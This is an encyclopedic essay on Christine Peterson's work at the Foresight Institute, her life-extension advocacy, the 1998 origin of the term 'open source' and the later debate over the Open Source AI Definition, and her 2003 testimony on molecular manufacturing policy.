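# Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute and the term "open source"

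## Peterson's work at the Foresight Institute and on life extension

Christine L. Peterson is an American writer, lecturer and forecaster who co-founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, in 1986. The institute set out to prepare society for advanced nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things with every atom in a chosen place, and now also works on AI, longevity and other technologies. Peterson has a bachelor's degree in chemistry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She has held various offices at Foresight for much of its history, and she lectures on extending healthy human life. Outside these fields, people know her mostly for proposing the term "open source software" in 1998.

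### How Foresight began

Peterson's interest in nanotechnology grew out of environmental concerns. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, *Christine Peterson on the '80s futurist movement and its lessons* (2017), she recalled that she and her college friends feared overpopulation and running out of resources. Space settlements looked like a remedy because they could use asteroids for raw material and constant sunlight for power. But the up-front cost was immense, and the American space programme was faltering. Nanotechnology grew out of chemistry, which is comparatively cheap, and it seemed able to relieve the same pressures. Many of Foresight's first members also moved from space settlement to nanotechnology, having come from the L5 Society, a group that campaigned for free-standing colonies in space.

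The technical idea came from K. Eric Drexler, a fellow undergraduate at MIT. He reasoned that since living cells already build complicated things with molecular machinery, engineers should be able to design artificial machinery to do similar work better. Drexler made this argument for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Peterson commented on the drafts and spent about five years in a job she took purely for the money, much of which went toward finishing the book.

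Peterson and Drexler founded Foresight as his book came out. According to the institute's own history, its purpose was to secure the benefits of the technologies Drexler described while preventing accidents, deliberate misuse and unintended consequences. When Wiblin asked why they had not simply gone into a laboratory, Peterson answered that they could foresee military uses as well as medical and environmental benefits, and did not want to be alone with that knowledge. He then suggested that the preparation might have been premature, since the technology had not arrived three decades later. She conceded that she could not tell. Nobody can rerun history without Foresight, so any judgment either way would be a gut feeling.

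### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Peterson has devoted much of her lecturing to distinguishing two meanings of "nanotechnology". The broad sense covers any work with very small materials and devices. Foresight was already contending with this usage in November 1987, when a British trade journal applied the word to anything with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The United States adopted much the same definition for its National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that began in 2000. Foresight developed around the narrow sense, molecular manufacturing, in which systems of molecular machines build large objects to atomic precision.

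The Foresight Institute's *Foresight co-founder on the future of the human lifespan* summarises a 2015 interview in which Peterson arranged the two senses as stages. The first stage is nanomaterials, such as the coating on stain-resistant trousers, the second is nanoscale devices, and the last is systems of molecular machines. She said the world was then moving from the first stage to the second.

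Drexler's picture of the last stage changed. In 1986 he imagined swarms of microscopic "assemblers", some able to copy themselves. Later analysis favoured a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. Machinery inside it would move reactive molecular fragments to exact positions, where they would bond to the workpiece, and larger robotic equipment would then join the small parts into a finished product. The new design was more efficient and did not need the self-copying swarms behind the "gray goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators cause vast destruction. According to Foresight, that scenario had put many scientists off the subject.

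The distinction matters because success in the broad field is little evidence of progress in the narrow one. Drexler drew it himself in an open letter to the American president, published by Edge, which contrasted the broad field that governments were then funding with the molecular manufacturing he had meant when he introduced the word. Peterson's three stages blur the distinction a little by suggesting that better fabrics lead gradually to molecular factories. Foresight was franker while preparing the technology roadmap it released with the Battelle Memorial Institute in 2007. A background document for the project described "a daunting implementation gap" between existing nanostructures and the productive systems Foresight hoped for.

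She also told Wiblin that the scientific controversy was over. She said that an experiment had shown that people could place atoms precisely, and that the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and Drexler's best-known critic, had mainly wanted to end public talk of the dangers. Her account is too generous to her side. Researchers did arrange 35 xenon atoms into the IBM logo in 1989, but moving atoms on a surface is far short of building machines that make large objects by controlled chemistry. Smalley was still arguing in 2003, in a published debate with Drexler, that assemblers of Drexler's kind were physically impossible.

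### Was she Foresight's "long-time president"?

The masthead of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists Drexler as president and Peterson as secretary-treasurer and newsletter editor in October 1988. The third director was James C. Bennett, who had helped to found the institute. Peterson was executive director by June 1997, according to Tech Insider's *Biography* (1997), and still held that title in 1998. She had become president by 14 June 2000, the date of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), and she testified to Congress under that title in 2003.

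Peterson's first presidency had ended by August 2004, when Foresight Institute (2004) announced the appointment of Scott Mize, an entrepreneur, and made her vice president for public policy, legislative issues and education. Forman (2005), in *Foresight appoints new president*, reported that Marc Lurie, a lawyer and software executive, had replaced Mize. Pearl Chin, a materials scientist and management consultant, followed in June 2007 after "a lengthy search", according to Foresight Institute's *Dr. Pearl Chin named Foresight President* (2007). The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall succeeded Chin in February 2009, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009). Peterson was a vice president under all four. However, an undated biography, SVOD's *Christine Peterson*, calls her president of the "Foresight Nanotech Institute",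 a name used only from 2005 to 2009. She may have filled in as president during the search that ended with Chin's appointment.

Hall was still president at a conference in January 2010. Peterson was president again by December 2011, when Foresight Institute's *Holiday Greetings from Foresight!* introduced Larry Millstein, a patent lawyer and biochemist, as her elected successor. Steven Burgess later served as interim president until Julia Bossmann took over in the institute's thirtieth year, according to Foresight's announcement at the time. Burgess was president again when Foresight chose its first class of fellows, according to University of Pittsburgh's *ChemE Professor Christopher Wilmer Joins Foresight Institute’s Inaugural Class of Fellows*. In 2017, Foresight Institute's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* listed Peterson as co-founder and projects director. Foresight Institute's *Christine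 L. Peterson* now lists her as "Co-Founder & Past President", and Allison Duettmann is chief executive.

Peterson's terms as president add up to somewhere between four and nine of the institute's forty years. She did much of her work in other roles, so "long-time leader" is a fairer description than "long-time president".

### What the work consisted of

Foresight never had laboratories of any size, and Peterson told Wiblin that its method was to find the right people and get them into one room. According to the institute's older biography of her, she often directed the technical conferences, organised the Feynman Prizes and chaired the members' Vision Weekends.

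The first conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, drew scientists from fields that had little contact with one another, including protein design, atomic imaging and molecular electronics. The second, in November 1991, was by invitation only and was meant to start collaborations across disciplines. A year later, Foresight admitted investors, students and policymakers from three continents. It held seventeen more technical conferences between 1993 and 2014, many with a day of tutorials beforehand so that specialists could learn the basics of one another's subjects.

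The Feynman Prizes are named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who proposed in 1959 that people might one day manoeuvre matter atom by atom. The first went in 1993 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech, for modelling a molecular tool that would remove single hydrogen atoms from a structure. In 1995 Nadrian Seeman won for building cubes and other solid shapes out of DNA. Since 1997 Foresight has given one prize for theory and one for experiment every year. Fraser Stoddart, who won in 2007, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry nine years later for molecular machines. The annual prizes reward incremental progress, but the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, on offer since 1996, comes closest to testing the founding idea. It requires a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and it was still unclaimed when Foresight wrote up its first three decades.

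Foresight also held smaller gatherings for members. Its "Senior Associates", who pledged five years of financial support, met annually to exchange contacts and sometimes to work on projects. At the November 1995 meeting they took on computer security, a nanotechnology database and putting Foresight's material on the Web. Foresight educated the public through its newsletter, press briefings and occasional disputes. When *Scientific American* published a sceptical article in 1996, Foresight replied online and an extended debate followed.

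Peterson has sat on many advisory bodies, including California's Blue Ribbon Task Force on Nanotechnology, the editorial board of NASA's *Nanotech Briefs* and the advisory board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. She recalls that when Luke Muehlhauser took charge of MIRI, he interviewed people who had run nonprofits, including her. She thinks he learned the lessons much faster that way than he would have by spending years in another organisation. Her own advice on running a nonprofit is to stay small and tolerate no office politics. She expected Foresight to remain tiny in any case, because few people can get passionate about a balanced view of technology.

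### Two books

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler and Peterson with Gayle Pergamit, restates the case for molecular manufacturing for readers with no technical background. Peterson's biographies call it "the nanotechnology book to give your mom". It mixes basic explanation with short scenarios of life once the technology exists. The book argues that precise control of matter could clean up industry and transform medicine, but that people could also abuse it, so the public has reason to understand it early.

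The second book, *Leaping the Abyss* (1997) by Peterson and Pergamit, describes the DesignShop, an intensive group workshop that the consulting firm MG Taylor had developed. According to Bootstrap Institute's *Christine L. Peterson*, they wanted to bring the process to organisations that face complex problems. They claim that a well-run group can reach "group genius" and solve problems that ordinary meetings cannot. Peterson applied the idea at Foresight, which tried the format at a weekend for 200 people in May 1999 and used it from 2014 for a series of two-and-a-half-day workshops.

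### The case for longer life

Peterson's interest in life extension follows from her interest in nanotechnology. In Drexler's view, disease and ageing result from badly arranged atoms, so a technology that rearranges atoms should be able to repair them. Peterson wrote in a 2007 post, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Christine Peterson on Healthy Life Extension* (2007), that to benefit from the expected advances, people need to "stick around long enough for them to arrive".

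She gave Wiblin several reasons for treating ageing as a problem for society, not just for individuals. She argued that it takes more years of human life than any disease, by orders of magnitude. It destroys expertise just as people have finished acquiring it. Medicine has lengthened life without lengthening health to match, which means more years of frailty and dementia at enormous expense, and poorer countries now face that expense before they are rich enough to bear it. The last two points hold whatever one thinks of radical life extension. The first depends on how lost years are counted. Measured against today's normal lifespan, a death at 85 loses few years or none, and the total is huge only if one assumes that the same person would have lived far longer without ageing.

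Wiblin also raised the concern that someone who cares about future generations might do more good by preventing a catastrophe than by lengthening present lives. Peterson replied that not everyone needs to work on ageing and that each person should look for where their effort counts most. This is sensible, but it does not settle which of the two would do more good.

Her practical advice comes from years of talks to technical audiences. Slashdot's *Ask a Question To Christine Peterson* mentions one, "Life Extension for Geeks", which she gave at the technology conference Gnomedex, and Penguicon's *Penguicast Episode 0007* (2007) includes part of another, "Life Extension: Good News, Bad News, Weird News". She also chaired the Personalized Life Extension Conferences, which her biography lists as for-profit work, so she has had a business interest in life extension as well as advocating it.

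In a 2009 talk, Peterson explained the strategy behind the advice. She said lifespans were rising by two or three months a year, and that gaining another nine or ten months a year would bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds a year of life for every year that passes. Neither pills nor the medical nanomachines that the researcher Robert Freitas had designed on paper could do that. Until better treatments arrived, she said, people could only try to stay alive with whatever crude means existed.

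Most of those means were ordinary. She told her listeners to lose excess weight, walk 10,000 steps a day, reduce stress from things like a bad job, a bad relationship or a long commute, and have their blood tested while healthy so that later changes would show. More adventurously, she took resveratrol, a plant compound sold as an anti-ageing supplement, and mentioned a $14,000-a-year treatment to lengthen telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes. She warned that supplements can do harm, and said she had done "some dumb stuff" herself in 25 years of taking them. She also warned that hormones are risky, especially when taken on the advice of a health-food clerk. She thought most doctors knew nothing about life extension and were poor guides to it.

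The evidence she offered was uneven, and she was partly aware of this. She complained that newspapers mistake correlation for cause, and gave the recent example of runners having better telomeres. Perhaps, she said, the runners had simply looked after themselves for decades. Yet in the same talk she encouraged people by claiming that three months of better diet and exercise can switch some 500 genes on or off. A change in gene activity does not show that people will live longer, and she cited no trial in which people on a programme like hers outlived anyone else. Plenty of ordinary medical evidence supports exercise and a healthy weight without such a trial, but the case for the supplements needs one.

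The objection on record comes from a fellow advocate of longer life. Fight Aging!'s *Christine Peterson on Technology and Longevity* (2015) argued that tinkering with one's own health can bring only a tiny gain at best, that nobody can ever know whether it worked, and that only research into repairing the damage of ageing will make a real difference. Peterson replied in the comments that she agreed such research was the priority. In 2017 she told Wiblin that she liked the repair strategy of Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist whose programme Fight Aging! supports. De Grey wants to repair about seven kinds of cellular and molecular damage periodically instead of stopping the processes that cause them. Peterson expected some of his ideas to work and others to need changes. She was sure such work could help listeners in their twenties, and thought it quite possible that it could help her own generation.

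Peterson recommends cryonics for people who die before life-extension treatments arrive. It stores a dead person at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. She signed up with the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in the mid-1980s, and Fight Aging! quotes her reason for joining as "I do not see a down side." In 1988 she extended the idea to wildlife, proposing in Foresight's newsletter that field workers and existing cold-storage facilities collect and freeze tissue from endangered species so that future technology could restore them. She told Wiblin that a young person can cover the cost of cryonics with cheap life insurance plus a few hundred dollars a year in dues, while an uninsured eighty-year-old might pay just under $100,000.

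Wiblin put the chance of revival at 5 or 10 percent. Peterson rated the technical odds as "excellent" and worried more about whether the storage organisations would survive social upheaval. She granted that freezing does damage, but said a frozen patient can wait as long as necessary. She expected that by the time anyone attempts a revival, doctors will know what a healthy body looks like down to its molecules, leaving only the engineering problem of moving molecules to where they belong. That knowledge can guide the repair of a heart, or any other organ that is much the same from one person to the next, but it cannot supply a particular person's memories. Those have to survive the freezing in some readable form, and her optimism about repair gives no reason to think that they do.

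## The term "open source": its origin, meaning and earlier uses

Peterson's best-known contribution, the term "open source", began as a side issue in Foresight's work on computer security. In late 1997 a group met weekly at the institute, where she was executive director, to discuss how to make software secure. Foresight expected both nanotechnology and AI to depend on reliable software, and the group had come to see free software as a promising way to get it. Anyone may run, study, change and share free software. The group wanted to promote it, but the name made that harder.

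In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) writes that newcomers took the "free" in "free software" to mean that the software cost nothing. Someone then had to explain that it meant "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", which drew the conversation away from the software. She says that nobody in the group objected to the politics of the older name, but they wanted one that a beginner could understand without a long explanation.

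The matter became urgent in January 1998, when Netscape announced that it would release its web browser's source code, the human-readable text that programmers write and edit. Eric Raymond, a programmer known for his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, came to California to work with Netscape on the plan.

### The first week of February 1998

On the evening of 2 February, Raymond and others met at Foresight's office in Los Altos to work out their message. The others included Brian Behlendorf, a founder of the group behind the Apache web server, and Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer. They still used the term "free software", or in Behlendorf's case "source code available" software. At some point during Raymond's visit, Peterson joined his phone call with Netscape staff and told them that the field needed a new name. They agreed, but nobody had one to suggest.

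Peterson thought of "open source software" between that meeting and the next, and tried it on at least four people. Drexler, Anderson and the programmer Mark S. Miller liked it. A friend in marketing said the word "open" was already overused. Peterson thought he was probably right, but she had nothing better. She also doubted that programmers would take advice on naming from someone who did not program, so Anderson offered to help.

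The next meeting was on 5 February at VA Research, Larry Augustin's Linux company, and was mainly about which businesses to approach. Anderson slipped "open source" into a sentence about something else. Nobody reacted, but a few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing. Near the end, the group discussed terminology. Jon "maddog" Hall, joining by phone, mentioned "freely distributable" and "cooperatively developed". Raymond listed "free software", "open source" and "sourceware" as the main options. Anderson argued for "open source", Raymond backed him, and Peterson said little. About a tenth of her notes from the meeting concern the name.

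Raymond then did much of the persuading. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, approved the term the following day. Bruce Perens, a developer of the Debian version of Linux, announced it on 9 February, and later that month he and Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to promote and protect the term.

Use of the term outside this circle was less consistent. Peterson writes that Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly & Associates were both using it by late February. Mitchell Baker (2008), a leader of the Mozilla project that grew out of Netscape's release, reprinted the company's announcement of 23 February. In it, Netscape called Raymond an "open-source developer and advocate" and quoted both him and Torvalds using the phrase. But it described its own release as "free client source code". In a notice for a meeting of leading developers, O'Reilly called the browser an "open source"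 release but named the meeting the "Freeware Summit".

At that summit, on 7 April, Tim O'Reilly took a straw poll on the name. Guido van Rossum (1998), in *Open Source Summit Trip Report*, wrote three days later that "free software" and "freeware" got almost no support and that "open source" tied with "sourceware". The press release, O'Reilly's *Open Source Pioneers Meet in Historic Summit* (1998), recommended both winning terms. A year later, O'Reilly's *Summit Highlights Business Case for Open Source* (1999) simplified this, saying that the summit "adopted" one of them. The developers at the summit had clearly given up on "free software" by April, but "open source" had not yet beaten "sourceware". The attendees were not a neutral group, since the published list does not include Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement.

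### How well the evidence supports her account

Peterson wrote her account in January 2006, almost eight years after the events, and published it in February 2018. It is a late recollection by someone with a stake in the story, but Raymond endorsed it in a comment under the article, saying that it matched his memory in every respect. He added that he had raised the issue of terminology at the meeting himself, and that he had picked out "open source" as the winner the first or second time he heard it. His comment adds some support, though he was also recalling events from twenty years earlier and had just read her version.

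A document from the time is much better evidence. On 10 February 1998, in *Open Source Software*, Jim Choate (1998) forwarded an essay in which Raymond proposed replacing "free software" with "open source". Raymond wrote that the new term "was suggested by non-hacker Chris Peterson, observing for the Foresight Institute". He wrote this within days of the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent it, so it settles who suggested the term.

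The essay is harder to reconcile with a detail in Peterson's article. She recalled that an early account by Raymond on the OSI's website listed her as present but did not credit her with the term until Anderson spoke to him. Either Anderson spoke to him within days, or Raymond omitted the credit from some other account.

The sources also disagree about the date. Raymond's 1998 essay gives 5 February, but it is unclear whether he means the brainstorming or his meeting with Netscape the day before it. His later essay, *The Origins of 'Open Source'*, and the Open Source Initiative's official history (2006) both put the brainstorming on 3 February. Perens suspects that the 3rd is wrong. The official history also places Michael Tiemann at the meeting, whereas Peterson places him at Foresight's office on the 2nd, so the history may combine two gatherings. The 5th is the best choice because it appears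 in the earliest document.

The Foresight Institute's *1998*, a page for its fortieth anniversary, gives conflicting dates for the coinage. It opens by placing the coinage in one of the weekly meetings of late 1997 and ends by dating it to "1997 in our office", but the middle describes the events of February 1998. The only source the page lists is Peterson's article, in which she finds the phrase between the meetings of 2 and 5 February. The 1997 date is almost certainly a mistake. The group recognised the need for a name in 1997, but Peterson didn't find it until 1998.

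### What the term means

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) states in its first sentence that open source means more than access to the source code, which is all the term suggests to someone hearing it for the first time. It then sets ten conditions for a program's licence. The licence must let anyone give the program away or sell it as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty. It must allow modified versions, and it must not exclude any group of people or any field of use, including business. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, so a deliberately scrambled version does not count.

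Perens drafted the text of the Open Source Definition in June 1997 as the Debian Free Software Guidelines, Debian's rules for which programs it would accept. In February 1998 he removed the references to Debian and renamed the text the Open Source Definition.

Because of this history, open source and free software cover nearly the same programs. Perens says the two kinds of licence are "effectively the same thing", and Debian (1998) described open source that March as a "promotional program for free software". Supporters of the two terms differ mainly in the reasons they give for sharing code.

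A company can put its source code on the Web and still forbid others to change it or pass it on, and such software is not open source under the definition. People used the term more loosely from the start. According to O'Reilly, the April summit defined open source as software whose code users can get and adapt, and left out any right to redistribute it. Raymond and Perens had hoped to prevent such loose use by registering "Open Source" as a certification mark, but the United States trademark office would not register such a descriptive phrase. The OSI can refuse to approve a licence, but it has no trademark with which to stop a company from using the term.

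In intelligence work, an "open source" is a public, unclassified source of information, such as a newspaper. Peterson knew of this older, unrelated meaning. Raymond liked the overlap because it linked the new label to an established field without any ideology.

### Stallman's objection

According to Raymond's essay of February 1998, Stallman was willing to use the term alongside his own as long as the new definition was no weaker than Debian's guidelines. An early history page by the Open Source Initiative says that he "flirted with adopting the term, then changed his mind".

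He granted that a program gives its users the same freedom whatever people call it, but he objected in the GNU Project's *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"* that different words convey different ideas. He argued that people who hear only that shared code is reliable and cheap never learn to value the freedom to control their own software, so they may give it up when a proprietary program works better. He also complained that companies were already stretching the label "open source" to cover businesses built largely on non-free products. His later essay, the GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, adds that using the new name credits the movement's work to a philosophy that hardly mentions freedom.

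The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* (2018) replied that opening a discussion with the word "free" made listeners think about price, so campaigners then had to explain that they meant liberty. It argued that talking about how developers work together let businesses adopt the software, and that users got the same rights either way. On this view, freedom was still the foundation, but campaigners no longer opened with it.

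Stallman's objection applies only weakly to Peterson, who wanted to remove a confusion about price and still recommends "free software" for audiences who prefer it. It applies more strongly to Raymond. In 1998 he wrote that the old name made "corporate types nervous", and later that most of the harm came from its association with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He wanted a label that kept those subjects out of the conversation, which is what Stallman feared. Perens had hoped that open source would lead business people to Stallman's ideas. Within about a year he had decided that open source needed help, and he called for a return to the older language in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again* (Perens, 1999).

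The term "open source" also falls short of Peterson's own standard, since newcomers still need an explanation. They no longer ask about price, but many assume that software is open source if its code is visible. Even so, the new term is an improvement, because the misunderstanding is at least about source code.

### Who used the phrase first

Peterson wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had confirmed any use of "open source" for software before 1998. Several people have since pointed to earlier uses, and the clearest comes from Caldera, a Linux company in Utah. Its press release of 10 September 1996 announced an "open-source code model" for the DOS operating system. Thomas McWilliams (1996) posted the release to an online discussion group under the title *Caldera to release DOS source code*.

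Caldera's terms would not have met the later definition. Individuals could use the source code at no cost, but anyone redistributing the product commercially had to buy a licence for a small fee. One of Peterson's defenders argued from this that Caldera meant something else by the phrase. That is only partly right, because the release also applied the phrase to Linux and praised the help that users give one another "in an open-source development environment", which is very close to how people use the words now. Peterson's statement covered any use of the phrase for software, whatever the licence, so the release disproves it.

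There are older examples. Lunduke (2021), in *Who really coined the term 'Open Source'?*, quotes the programmer Jerome Schneider, who said in August 1993 that he would release his Windows tools with their source code because "Open Source is best for everyone in the long run". A message of December 1990 credited the "open source policy" of BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, with letting users move their software between machines. A member of an OSI mailing list also found that message in a 2004 search, made after a critic challenged the OSI's right to the term. The search, reported in *compatibility and the OSD*, found sixteen messages from 1981 to 1990 that contained both the phrase and the word "software".

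Some of Lunduke's examples are not valid because they use "open source" in the intelligence sense, to mean published information. He credits Tony Patti, the editor of a cryptography journal, with the earliest confirmed use by an individual. In May 1990 Patti defended the free circulation of "open-source/published material", including software based on published algorithms, but he was using the term in the intelligence sense. A 1987 government document that Patti quoted and a 1989 message about "open source information" on computer viruses use it in the same way.

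Lyle Ball, Caldera's former head of public relations, made the boldest claim. In a letter that the blogger drink (2018) published in *On the term "Open Source"*, he said that Caldera, Torvalds and Hall had all used the phrase broadly since 1995. The press release supports his claim about Caldera, but his claim about Torvalds and Hall is harder to believe. Hall took part in the VA Research meeting, where by Peterson's account he suggested two other phrases, and Raymond presented "open source" that same week as a new label that Torvalds had just approved.

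Peterson was therefore not the first person to use the words "open source" about software. She may well have arrived at them independently, since "open" and "source" are an obvious pair and she remembers considering the phrase and finding it only good enough. But Caldera's release had been public for more than a year, and no document can show that she had never seen or heard the phrase. "Coined" is too strong a word, but she deserves credit for the proposal that led to the term's adoption. The earlier uses were scattered descriptions, and none started a movement or produced a definition. Her suggestion reached people who were looking for a name and could spread it, and within days they had attached it to a set of rules.

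### AI models with public weights and private data

The Open Source Definition assumes that a program has source code, but an AI model has no exact equivalent. Developers write code that trains the model on a large body of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a company publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own machines and train it further. But without the training code and data, they cannot rebuild the model or fully investigate why it behaves as it does.

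The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that this means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and list where others can get the parts that are public or for sale, but they do not have to release the data itself.

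A model with only public weights therefore does not meet the definition, even though many companies call such models open source. A model whose developer publishes the weights and code but only describes the data can meet it, though critics think it should not. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by FOSS Force (2024), called the definition "terrible" because it allows training data, which he regards as a neural network's real source code, to stay secret. In an OSI forum thread, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, another critic attacked a comparison between missing data and the proprietary system libraries that some open source programs rely on. The critic argued that users can still run and check a program that depends on such libraries, whereas the training data shapes the model itself.

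The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its position largely on legal grounds. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. European copyright law also allows some training on protected works but gives no right to redistribute them. The OSI's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, adds that a stricter rule would leave open source AI with only a tiny niche.

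These are good reasons for withholding data, but they do not show that users can do without it. The weights are often enough for someone who wants to adapt a model to a new task, but finding out what a particular set of records taught the model requires the records themselves. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James praised a study in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. She wrote that this was possible only because Olmo is open source AI, but the researchers used the full training dataset, which the OSI's definition does not require developers to release. Her claim that open source AI lets people study and modify a model "without restriction" is true of Olmo, but not of every model that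 could meet the definition.

Other critics think the definition asks too much. Joomla Community Magazine reported the complaint that no major commercial model met it. Some people describe openness as a spectrum, but Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, answered that open source is a threshold that a system either meets or misses. Lawmakers have a practical reason to want a threshold. The European Union's AI Act exempts open source systems from some of its duties, so regulators need to know which systems qualify. A separate label for models that miss the threshold would reduce the pressure to stretch the term. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* describes one such proposal, for models released without their training data.

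The two sides still disagree. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that Perens and Amanda Brock, a former OSI board member, still rejected the definition nearly a year after its release. The OSI had planned to update it by the last quarter of 2026. That October, the OSI was still gathering opinions at small private discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), and on 1 December its website still listed version 1.0.

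## Openness in nanotechnology and sensor policy

Peterson thought nanotechnology, like software, would be safer and more widely shared if people developed it in the open. She made this case on 9 April 2003 to the US House Committee on Science, which was considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund federal nanotechnology research. The other witnesses were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, and the political theorist Langdon Winner.

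### Four dangers and the case against a ban

Peterson's written testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), focused on molecular manufacturing because she expected the nanomaterials of the time to have only modest effects on society. She listed four dangers and a remedy for each.

Peterson's first concern was accidents. Machines that can build complex objects might also copy themselves excessively, as bacteria do. Her remedy was a set of safety rules that Foresight had drafted and that companies would need to adopt. The second concern was economic disruption, for which she recommended education and training. This is her weakest remedy, because retraining is slow and she expected very rapid change once the technology passed certain points. The third was lack of access. Patents on basic molecular parts might make products too expensive for many people, so she wanted to discourage such patents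 and consider "open source"-style terms for publicly funded research.

She considered the fourth danger, deliberate abuse, the most serious. Someone might build conventional weapons very quickly, watch a whole population through nanoscale sensors, or make new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones. She proposed countering this with an open international research programme among the democracies, a parallel project on verifying arms control, and better controls on chemical weapons.

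The safety rules were the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. They recommend designing self-copying machines to depend on artificial "vitamins" and energy sources that nature does not supply, and to run only with encrypted authorisation. Kurzweil told the committee that their central principle was keeping non-biological replicators out of the natural environment. The guidelines also call for denying technology and markets, where possible, to those who refuse to follow them. Such rules can prevent accidents among builders who want to be careful but offer little protection against someone who wants to do harm.

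Peterson responded to calls for a delay or a ban by saying that many countries were already spending money on nanotechnology in the hope of economic and military advantage. She argued that if law-abiding nations stopped, they would give others the lead, and she compared this to unilateral disarmament. But the spending she cited was on nanotechnology in the broad sense, which she had just told the committee to keep separate from molecular manufacturing. She herself said that doubts about feasibility were blocking funding for a project to build molecular factories. Her argument also works better against a ban by one country than against an agreement among many. If inspectors could verify an arms control treaty, as she hoped, they might also be able to verify a pause.

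She added that waiting could make the technology more dangerous. In 2003 a project to achieve molecular manufacturing would have had to be large, which would have made it easy to monitor. As laboratory tools improved around the world, development would become possible in places that were harder to monitor. The safest course might therefore be a fast, well-funded project that all interested parties could observe. She cited estimates that it would take 10 to 15 years.

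A large project is easier to watch, but watching it would not stop smaller projects from appearing once the tools were cheap enough, and these could copy its results. Starting early helps only if the first project produces working defences or an inspection system that can find small laboratories. Peterson proposed work on inspection but did not explain how it would find such laboratories.

### Sharing the designs

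Peterson told the committee to think of simple molecular gears, bearings and motors as an alphabet that everyone would build on, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Her written testimony cited a paper by Bryan Bruns, a sociologist and Foresight Senior Associate, on how such sharing might work.

In *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, Bruns (2001) pointed out that hardware is harder to share than software. Programmers get copyright easily and can license their code to everyone. Control over physical devices usually depends on patents, which are costly and uncertain to obtain. A patent holder could still license an invention to everyone without charge, or companies could put their patents into a common pool. Inventors who did not want a patent could publish their idea so that nobody else could patent it.

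Bruns's cautionary example was RasMol, a program for viewing molecules. Its author put it in the public domain, and more than 15,000 sites came to use it. Companies then sold closed products based on its code. He thought this strengthened the case for licences that make people disclose their changes. He also looked at 34 companies with nanotechnology activities. None had yet built its business around open source, but most supplied materials, equipment or research services, which they could sell whether or not the designs were open.

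Peterson's worry about patents was reasonable. A decade later, *Open-source nanotechnology* (2013) argued that the Bayh-Dole Act had let American universities restrict access to fundamental research, and that overlapping patents were holding the field back. Its criticism was about nanotechnology in general, not molecular factories, but it described the problem she had warned of.

Bruns made the bolder claim that open designs could make nanotechnology safer, because outsiders could find mistakes and check that the safety features were there. He assumed that good design could make ordinary uses safe, that nobody could keep the technology secret for long, and that people would need defences against weapons made with it. He admitted that openness might also spread dangerous knowledge sooner and make safety features easier to remove, but he thought the long-term danger would be much the same because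 the secrets would get out anyway. In *Open-Sourcing Nanotechnology*, a notice on Foresight's own website, Gunderson wrote that the safety claim needed more scrutiny.

A delay can matter even if secrecy eventually fails. If defences take ten years to build, it matters greatly whether attackers get the designs in the second year or the twelfth. Bruns suggested licences that require users to follow safety guidelines, but a weapon-maker would ignore the licence, and such terms would probably break the Open Source Definition's rule against excluding any field of use. His better answer was that designers could build in safety features that take rare skills to remove. He twice made this kind of reassurance conditional on the absence of advanced AI, which looks much harder to assume now than it did in 2001.

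Peterson's international programme needs less openness than Bruns's proposal. To verify that a laboratory is not making weapons, inspectors have to see its work but do not have to publish its designs for anyone to reuse. Peterson did not separate these two kinds of openness in her testimony. She also did not reconcile the programme with her warning that it would be "militarily disastrous" if no democracy developed the technology first. The two are in tension because a country that fears a rival will develop it first has a strong reason to keep its best results secret.

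### Could anyone build it, and who should decide?

These proposals mattered only if molecular manufacturing was possible, and Peterson knew that many scientists doubted it. Her one request for the bill was a review in which supporters and critics would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. Until someone settled the question, she said, Congress could not fund a serious project or study its effects properly.

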